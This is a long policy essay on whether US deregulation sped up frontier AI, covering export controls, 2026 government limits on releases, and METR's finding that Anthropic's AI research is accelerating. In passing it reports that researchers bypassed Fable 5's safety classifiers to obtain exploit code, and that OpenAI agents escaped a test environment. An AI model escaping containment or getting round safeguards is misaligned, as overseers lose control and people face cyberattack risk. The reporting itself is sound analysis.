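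The lag could now grow to as much as nine months, according to Tom's Hardware. It reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that Anthropic has strengthened its defenses against distillation. If Chinese models fall that far behind over the next year, it will be hard to tell whether export controls or Anthropic's defenses were responsible.

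China's own chip industry is unlikely to make up the difference soon. IFP estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would produce 1% to 2% as much computing power in 2026 as American companies. This is partly because a second set of controls restricts China's access to chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but as Qian argues, extra power is little use without chips.

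### China has strict rules too

China's progress suggests that regulation alone does not keep a country away from the frontier. Its government adopted binding rules on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021, followed by rules on synthetic media and, in August 2023, on generative AI. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must keep the model's answers in line with "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its model. No American state safety law requires that kind of government approval before release.

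Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that controlling information was a central goal of all three sets of rules. They therefore mostly govern release and use. The generative AI rules exempt research and development on AI that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a lab can train a model of any size and use it to build the next one while its lawyers deal with the regulator.

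China requires approval before a model is released, yet its labs are within months of the frontier. Estimates of that lag use release dates, so they include any time a model spent waiting for approval. Differences in chips and money could account for the whole lag, so the approval rules may have added little to it.

But nobody can observe what would have happened in China without these rules. Its labs might have been closer to the frontier, or new companies might have entered the market. China's experience is also limited evidence about the effects of a cap on training compute or a ban on using new models for research, because China has imposed neither.

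The pace of AI development may also affect how strictly China regulates it. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Scott Singer and Sheehan argued that Beijing tends to tighten control when it feels confident about technology and the economy, and to loosen it when it fears falling behind. After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI before adopting them. The rules may seem to have done little harm to AI development partly because officials relaxed them when harm seemed likely.

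### Europe's missing labs

Europe has strict technology laws and none of the three record-setting labs, but the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models came too late to cause this. They began in August 2025, and American labs had by then set every ECI record since 2023. Investors may have expected strict rules earlier, because the European Commission proposed the act in 2021, and the EU's privacy law had already discouraged some investment in technology companies. Both effects could have contributed to Europe's position.

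The AI Act also imposes the same duties on OpenAI as on Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models, so it can't easily explain why OpenAI is so far ahead. The Act may still burden Mistral more, since the French company is smaller and depends more on European customers.

Capital is a better explanation. In September 2025, Mistral raised €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) and Anthropic raised $13 billion. If both companies had spent these sums on compute in the same way, the difference would equal about 14 months of growth at a fivefold increase a year. American labs can also draw on the budgets of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which no European company comes close to matching.

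Energy prices explain less of the gap than many people assume. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that companies in the EU paid two to three times as much for electricity as those in the United States. But in the cost breakdown IFP uses, energy makes up about 10% of the cost of an AI training cluster. Paying EU prices would raise the total by 10% to 20% and put a lab three to six weeks behind. Long waits for grid connections could delay Europe more than high prices do.

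The effect of market size is harder to judge. The EU has more people than the United States, but they are divided by language, national laws and separate capital markets. However, a European start-up can sell worldwide, just as American labs sell in Europe. Fragmentation probably hurts most by making it harder for a young company to grow quickly and raise its next, larger round of funding.

Britain and Japan have lighter AI rules than the EU, but neither has an independent frontier lab. Britain left the EU before the AI Act existed, and Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that imposes no fines. DeepMind began in London in 2010, but Google bought it in 2014 and has paid for its largest models since. Light regulation alone is evidently not enough to produce a frontier lab, though it might help a country that already has the capital.

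### Does a race with China justify deregulation?

The strongest version of the race argument is that if AGI brings decisive military or economic power, it matters a great deal whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it first. A lead of a few months could be enough to secure that power if AI systems then speed up their own development. In a close race, even a small delay from regulation would be dangerous, and rules are hard to repeal.

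Alexander accepts most of these premises but argues that safety rules add too little to training costs to affect the result. If the United States can train models ten times as large as China's, adding 1% to 2% to training costs reduces the advantage to about 9.8 times. Chip exports matter far more. If they cut the US advantage from IFP's figure of 11-fold to 1.7-fold, the US lead would shrink by 14 months, almost a hundred times the 4.5 days lost to a 2% rise in costs.

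That comparison is awkward for people who oppose safety rules because of China but support selling it chips. Alexander gives David Sacks as an example. Their best reply is that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia and take customers away from Huawei. IFP answers that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's. Beijing can also reserve part of the market for domestic chips, as it did when it restricted the H20.

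Copying further weakens the race argument. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress leaves Chinese labs less to copy. By the same reasoning, if deregulation speeds up American labs, Chinese labs get better models to learn from sooner, and the American lead in months may hardly change. Tighter chip controls and better protection of model weights are more direct ways to extend that lead.

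It is also unclear how far China is competing to build AGI. In written testimony to Congress, Chan said that some Chinese companies talk about reaching AGI, but that policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. They do so partly because they lack compute and capital. If China's main advantage is in using AI, American rules on hospitals, schools and factories could matter more to competition with China than rules on frontier labs. China's priorities could change quickly if its leaders came to believe that AGI was near.

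Another problem, according to Qian, is that supporters of the race argument rarely say how large a lead would be enough. When Qian asked people in Washington, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Without an answer, the argument counts against every rule, whether the United States is three months or three years ahead.

An estimate of how many months each rule delays AI development would make it possible to judge rules one by one, though the judgment could still depend on how the US lead is measured. A six-month halt could erase the whole lead by Raschka's three-month figure, but not by Epoch AI's seven-month average.

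## Government control over model releases in 2026

The Trump administration spent its first year removing rules on AI, but in 2026 US officials began deciding when American labs could release their best models. They forced Anthropic to withdraw a new model three days after its launch, then had OpenAI limit another new model to about 20 companies. Neither step stopped anyone from training models. The effect on frontier development therefore depends on how much a lab loses when it can't sell a model it has already built.

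### From Mythos to the June order

The policy changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April and withheld it because it was skilled at breaking into software. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, so officials could no longer rely on one company's caution to keep such abilities from attackers. The Commerce Department signed new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

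Trump canceled the signing of one order in May and signed a similar one on June 2. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text, which gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities.
- A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
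- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the trusted partners get the model first. In section 3(c), Trump ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory license or permit for AI models. Just Security, a legal website, argued that he couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute anyway.

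### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems.

On the evening of June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out every customer.

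The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

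More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. The government never published evidence of a specific threat, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified.

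Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on July 1. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

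The legal basis for the order was weak. Under export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that a model's future answers don't exist yet, and that BIS has said potential access alone doesn't count. BIS could in principle have added the model to its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was part of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025.

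### GPT-5.6 and a secret framework

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a launch in advance. OpenAI had been discussing the model with officials for a month and thought it might have to release it in stages, but it didn't expect officials to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

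OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the approved companies on June 26, and the administration cleared a wider release on July 8. The company had agreed to a request, but it did so two weeks after the government forced a competitor's model off the market. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that the export order is an implicit threat to every lab, so the process is voluntary in name only.

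The White House finished its framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. Various officials, rather than a single office, take part in each review. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that, as of mid-October, outsiders still didn't know exactly which models the framework covers or whether labs can share them with foreign governments.

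On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The June order had also given a leading role to an intelligence official, the director of the NSA. The Atlantic Council article recommends that CAISI review models instead, because it already tests frontier models under public agreements.

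### Why a late release is not a late model

A lab can use a model for research while customers wait for it. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The table shows how long the public waited in each case, and how far the frontier advances in that time at 14 ECI points a year.

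| Case | Who decided | Public wait | Equivalent progress | Known limits on the lab's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, until Fable 5 came out | Anthropic | 40 to 70 days | 1.5 to 2.7 points | None |
| Fable 5 withdrawal | Commerce Department | 19 days | 0.7 points | No access for foreign nationals |
| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI, at the White House's request | 12 days | 0.5 points | None |
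| Review under the August framework | The lab and the government | Up to 30 days before partners get access | 1.2 points | Limited access during the review |

Anthropic kept Mythos-level abilities from the public for longer than the two government interventions did combined. The withdrawal also doesn't affect an index based on release dates, because Fable 5 had already been released.

The last column matters more for the pace of development. Suppose a third of Anthropic's researchers were foreign nationals and had done no work for 19 days. With salaries at a third of development costs, the company would have lost about two days of research. The actual loss was surely smaller, because those researchers could still use older Claude models.

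The August framework could have a larger effect. During a review, labs would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. If researchers had to work with the previous model for 30 days after every advance, they would lose about 9% of their research effort, based on the earlier estimate of 9% per ECI point. However, officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release, so researchers may already have used them for weeks before a review began. The framework is voluntary, and "limited" access could still include the people who need the model most.

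Government demands can take up staff and computing power too. Anthropic promised to create teams for joint work with the government and provide "a significant compute allocation" for testing. If that allocation were 1% of its compute, Anthropic would fall behind by about two days. Before launching Fable 5, it had already doubled the number of employees working on safeguards against cyberattacks by moving people from other teams.

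### Lost sales, feedback and confidence

Withholding a model can slow later development by reducing the revenue that pays for compute. Anthropic was earning about $126 million a day in the second quarter. Assuming, purely for illustration, that Fable 5 would have added 10% to that, the 19-day withdrawal would have cost Anthropic about $240 million, roughly a week of its spending on research computing. Anthropic had $112 billion in cash, so it did not need to cut research to cover such a loss.

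A permanent 30-day delay before every release could slow development much more. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. If new models caused all of that growth, releasing each one a month late would leave revenue 12% lower at any given date than it would otherwise be. If compute were also lower by the same percentage, development would run 29 days behind. If new models caused only a quarter of the growth, development would run about a week behind. Either slowdown would take a year or more to appear, because labs book computing capacity so far ahead.

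The loss of user feedback is harder to measure. Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, yet within three days of launch the government had received a report of a technique for bypassing them. Wider use can reveal weaknesses that a test team misses, and it shows developers which harmless requests they are blocking by mistake. But Anthropic developed its new classifier while the public had no access, so the missing feedback didn't prevent a fix.

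Forecasts offer some evidence about investor confidence. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compared the company's estimates from before and during the withdrawal. The median forecast for Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, partly because Anthropic's popular coding tool ran on older models. The chance of a share sale by then fell from about 88% to 78%, and the low end of the forecast for Anthropic's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion.

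Most of that damage was temporary. FutureSearch raised the low end of its forecast to about $720 billion after the controls ended. Anthropic went public in November, about four weeks earlier than the median forecast, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. The forecasts are one company's judgment, and Anthropic had no public share price in June to check them against. They still suggest that a 19-day withdrawal had less effect on investors than the possibility of a permanent one.

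Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that release limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Chinese companies could win customers while an American model was unavailable. The framework also excludes open-weight models, including most of the best Chinese ones. A 30-day wait would cut the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in early December by about a third. But Raschka compared public models, and American labs would still have their newer models in-house. Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to train on a new model's answers.

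### Did deregulation lead to improvised control?

Critics across the political spectrum blame the administration for acting without settled rules. Conner works at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, and on the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the June order as the start of an involuntary approval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after a model was in use and had no agreed threshold for withdrawing it.

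One argument for written rules is that the government will intervene when a model seems dangerous, whether or not it has them. Without rules, officials use whatever legal power is available, and companies can't prepare. A lab that knows a review takes 30 days can plan to start selling on day 31. A lab that could lose its main product at a few hours' notice has to keep backup models ready, and its customers may hesitate to rely on its newest model. This uncertainty could discourage investment even if the government never uses the power again.

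Biden's order required reports but gave officials no way to stop a release, so it would not have solved this problem. When Trump revoked it, officials lost advance information more than they lost a legal process. His administration's decision to abandon the Diffusion Rule, which included an export category for model weights, had a more direct effect. In March, the administration also asked Congress not to create a new federal AI regulator, so it had to improvise when it wanted to act.

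A different explanation is that safety warnings led the government to intervene. Anthropic had told officials that Mythos was too dangerous to release, then began selling a model of the same class less than three months later. Given that warning, officials had reason to see a way around the safeguards as an emergency. On this view, a company that repeatedly describes its products as potentially catastrophic has little basis for objecting when the government takes it at its word.

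Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* gives more weight to what the models could do than to what anyone said about them. It argues that even committed opponents of regulation will reluctantly regulate once models are capable enough. The GPT-5.6 episode supports this, because officials limited the model even though OpenAI said it was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and that it fell short of the company's "critical" risk level.

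These explanations are compatible. Powerful models and warnings about them led the government to act, and the lack of rules shaped much of how it did so. If officials had published a standard for judging bypasses, Anthropic's finding that much weaker models could write the same exploit might have settled the matter in days. Anthropic has proposed such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard scores a bypass on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

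Officials might still have ignored a written process. They imposed the export controls ten days after Trump had ordered a voluntary framework, without waiting for agencies to finish it. The Atlantic Council article argues that a law couldn't stop a future administration from acting differently but would give courts a standard to enforce. Under its proposal, officials would have to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and send it to Congress within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewal. The need for written evidence might have prevented the 19-day withdrawal, though the time limit wouldn't have shortened it.

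The government can make its rules public without revealing secret tests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the example of export rules on encryption, which for decades set public limits on key length while the government's own methods stayed classified. A similar public threshold for AI would let developers know in advance that a model needed review, though someone would have to keep updating it as models improved.

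### Executives ask for written rules

*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier labs told Politico the improvised controls were more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. The industry had donated heavily to Trump's 2024 campaign, hoping he would leave AI alone. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some people in the industry wanted to return to Biden-style regulation.

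OpenAI wrote in its launch statement that this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default, and that it was working with the administration on a repeatable process. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants that power written into law and applied equally to all frontier labs.

OpenAI also proposed federal rules that would incorporate the California, New York and Illinois safety laws and override state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the plan would strengthen CAISI and have it measure recursive self-improvement. Most of the duties would be familiar to a company already subject to those state laws. A large lab that prefers written rules therefore does so partly because it knows it can meet them. Its executives also have an interest in making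 the current system sound as bad as possible.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The government had pressured Anthropic before it withdrew Fable 5. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models "for any lawful purpose", and Anthropic asked for exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that officials usually apply to companies linked to foreign adversaries.

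By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other models (Fortune, 2026). But by May the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic's technological lead gave it some protection from a government that was trying to punish it.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal district court in California largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security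 risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The direct financial effect looks small. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* reports that government contracts supply less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Losing all of those contracts would have set the company back by about two days. The effect on other customers could matter more. Anthropic warned investors that the designation and the February order might cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

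Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, which shows no sign of such a loss. thezvi considered that growth disappointing, but attributed the shortfall to unpopular Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI, a possible summer lull and customers' dislike of Fable 5's data rules. Anthropic had chosen to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Revenue might still have grown faster without the dispute, because the accounts don't show companies that never became customers. Any that chose OpenAI or Google instead would still have been paying for frontier research.

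## Did progress speed up after January 2025?

If removing federal rules sped up frontier AI development, progress should have picked up after January 20, 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's AI order, including its requirement that developers report on the largest training runs. Progress did speed up, but the clearest changes came several months before that date or about nine months after it.

### The speedup of 2024

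Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. An acceleration of that size would cut a seven-month doubling time to five months. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and labs' growing use of reinforcement learning.

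Growth in chip sales had just slowed. According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing power sold each quarter now takes nine months to double, compared with less than five in 2023. This suggests that new training methods sped up progress in 2024 more than extra hardware did, although labs were still installing chips from the 2023 surge.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's order starts the reporting duty |
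| Start of 2024 | Growth in chip sales falls from about sixfold to 2.5-fold a year |
| April 2024 | The ECI frontier speeds up by 90% |
| October 2024 | METR's time horizon speeds up by 40% |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's internal models start improving about 90% faster |

Both accelerations of 2024 came while Biden's order was in force, and before Trump's election in November gave investors a firm reason to expect its repeal. On timing alone, the order's reporting requirement explains the 2024 speedup better than the order's repeal does, though nobody thinks the requirement made AI advance faster.

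Epoch's score for the best model was 125.8 at the end of 2023, 142.3 at the end of 2024 and 154.0 at the end of 2025. It rose by 16.5 points in 2024, the last full year under Biden's order, and by 11.7 in 2025, the year Trump revoked it. This doesn't show that deregulation slowed progress, because the timing of releases put much of the gain in 2024. No model beat GPT-4 in the last nine months of 2023, and OpenAI's o1 set a record two weeks before the end of 2024. If GPT-4's true score were five points higher, the gains in the two years would be about the same.

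### How to find a break in a trend

Analysts usually look for a change of speed by fitting two straight lines that meet at an unknown date:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is time, τ is the date of the break, b is the yearly gain before it and b + c is the yearly gain after it. The analyst tries many values of τ, fits lines for each, and keeps the date with the smallest errors. If scores rose 8 points a year before the break and 15.2 after it, c would be 7.2 and the acceleration would be 90%.

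Searching for the best break date makes a break look more certain than it is, because two lines always fit at least as well as one. A fair test is to generate many artificial datasets with a single steady trend and the same scatter as the real data, find the best break in each, and count how often chance alone improves the fit as much. Repeating the search on random resamples of the models, or varying each score within its margin of error, shows how uncertain the date is.

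Those margins are wide for older models. Epoch's interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7 for the original GPT-4 and from 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. The growth rate before 2024 is therefore harder to estimate than the rate since. The method also assumes that the speed changed on a single date. If progress had been accelerating gradually all along, fitting two straight lines would still produce a "break" somewhere in the middle.

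Epoch's own dashboard starts its faster trend in September 2024 instead of April, because the first reasoning models came out that month. That is still four months before Trump took office. But a small change in early 2025 would be hard to spot, because no model in Epoch's data broke the record between December 17, 2024 and April 9, 2025.

### Anthropic's models improve twice as fast

Progress showed signs of speeding up again in spring 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 87 hours, up from about 12 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. But a single model's jump could have been a one-off, and outsiders couldn't see what Anthropic was building next.

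METR got a much closer look at Anthropic, where the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but was given free use of Anthropic's models.

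METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) includes a METR chart in which the yearly gain rises from about 15 points before October 2025 to about 29 afterward. METR put the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The result depends partly on models the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. An earlier estimate that left out the newest models was 1.7. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

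When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell to a factor of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's older models may understate their ability, which would exaggerate the company's later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Either way, the doubling at Anthropic is not yet evidence that the pace doubled across the frontier.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

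### How much of the speedup came from AI?

METR guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

This leaves little of the speedup for deregulation to explain. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times. The other 0.18 equals about 2.7 AECI points a year, and new hires, better data, new ideas and more money could all have contributed to it. Easier permits and tax breaks would speed up progress mainly by giving labs more compute, but METR didn't attribute the speedup to faster growth in training compute.

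The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redactions include the evidence on training compute. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

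Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the compute that goes into training a finished model. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

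If AI help multiplied research labor by 1.9 and Anthropic increased research compute by the same factor, both beyond their usual growth, progress would be 1.9 times as fast. The extra labor alone would make it 1.42 times as fast (1.9^0.55), accounting for 47% of the speedup. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half. That conclusion depends on how much Anthropic increased its research compute, which the company hasn't disclosed.

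If Tadepalli is right, policies that affect computing capacity could have contributed more than METR's guess implies. But deregulation is unlikely to have started the acceleration, because Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It would have ordered most of what it used in October 2025 before Trump took office, between April and October 2024. It would have ordered the capacity it used in October 2026 after he took office, when expectations of light regulation could have influenced the decision.

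### Earlier doubts about AI's help

METR had been skeptical of Anthropic's claims about productivity. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) recommended that the company survey more people, reframe its questions and offer more detailed answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The staff's estimates of how much AI raised their productivity had been rising quickly. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, researchers said in February that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and the average estimate for Mythos was fourfold. Todd trusted the trend more than the numbers, because a METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He doubted that AI's help was large enough to explain Mythos.

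In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff using the company's best internal model were reporting a twelvefold gain by October. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Under Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold increase in labor would make progress 3.9 times as fast if research compute had followed its usual trend. The 1.9-fold speedup in the benchmark results would need only 3.2 times as much labor. Either the staff are overestimating the gain, or much of the time they save goes to work that does little to improve the models.

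Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated from this that researchers were more than twice as productive, even though coding is only part of their job. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs than people do. Others at METR disagreed with him.

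Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

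The change in benchmark scores is better evidence than any of the surveys because it doesn't depend on how productive people feel. I have more confidence in METR's finding that progress sped up than in its 80% figure.

### What changed the forecasts

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. In the first revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes to the dates but added coding productivity and company revenue as evidence.

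The November update was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance of a demanding version of AGI, AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, before 2028.

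METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance that progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November. The group then compared several ways of estimating the date.

| What the forecasters extrapolated | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgment, at its recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
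| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extra research speed from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. If METR has overestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, the full model would give a later date, and some of the other methods probably would too.

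None of the methods uses deregulation as an input, and METR doesn't list it among the causes of the speedup. Deregulation may still have had an effect. A trend in benchmark scores already includes any effect of policy, so a forecaster can extend it without knowing why it is steep.

Lifland and colleagues' only assumption about policy is that there will be "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which they make when dating the Superhuman AI Researcher. Regulation could therefore make their dates too early, but the dates don't depend on further deregulation.

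### What the timing can't rule out

Comparing progress before and after January 2025 would miss effects that haven't arrived yet, such as those of data centers still under construction. If deregulation makes computing power grow faster, the increase should show up first in permits and orders, then in working chips, and only later in better models.

Investors can also act before a rule changes. Some may have committed money after the 2024 election because they expected years of light regulation, and companies would have used that money to buy chips well before permitting reform had any effect. The companies were also reporting fast-growing revenue and better models, which gave investors other reasons to spend more. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know what investors expected and how they would have changed their plans under stricter rules.

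Chinese labs, which the American rules didn't cover, offer a possible comparison. If repealing Biden's order had given American labs a large boost, their lead over Chinese labs should have grown. It hasn't clearly grown since January 2025, which counts against a large effect. But Chinese labs learn from American ones, so an American speedup would have helped them too. Washington also changed its chip controls in the same period, which may have affected the gap.

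Finally, the comparison assumes that Biden's order would have stayed as it was. Defenders of deregulation can reasonably object that it wouldn't have.

### Rules that might have followed

By 2026 there was far more reason to regulate frontier AI than when Biden signed his order. Mythos could break into software, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment, and AI was speeding up research on its own successors. A president who already received reports on every large training run might have started requiring approval for each run, and could have tried to stretch the Defense Production Act, the law behind the reports, to do so without waiting for Congress. On this argument, Trump's repeal of the order saved labs little work in 2025 but made a much stricter rule less likely in 2026.

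Even a modest change in that risk could matter more than the repeal's direct effect. If deregulation removed a 20% chance of a rule that would have delayed every American lab by six months, the expected gain would be 37 days. Ending the reporting duty probably saved about a day at most. A six-month delay would also set capabilities back further if it came while AI was speeding up its own development.

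The 20% is invented, and there are reasons to think the true chance was lower. Congress passed no law limiting frontier training under Biden. Governor Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024, so Trump's deregulation didn't stop it. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* describes how the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, succeeded a year later with SB 53, which requires much less of developers.

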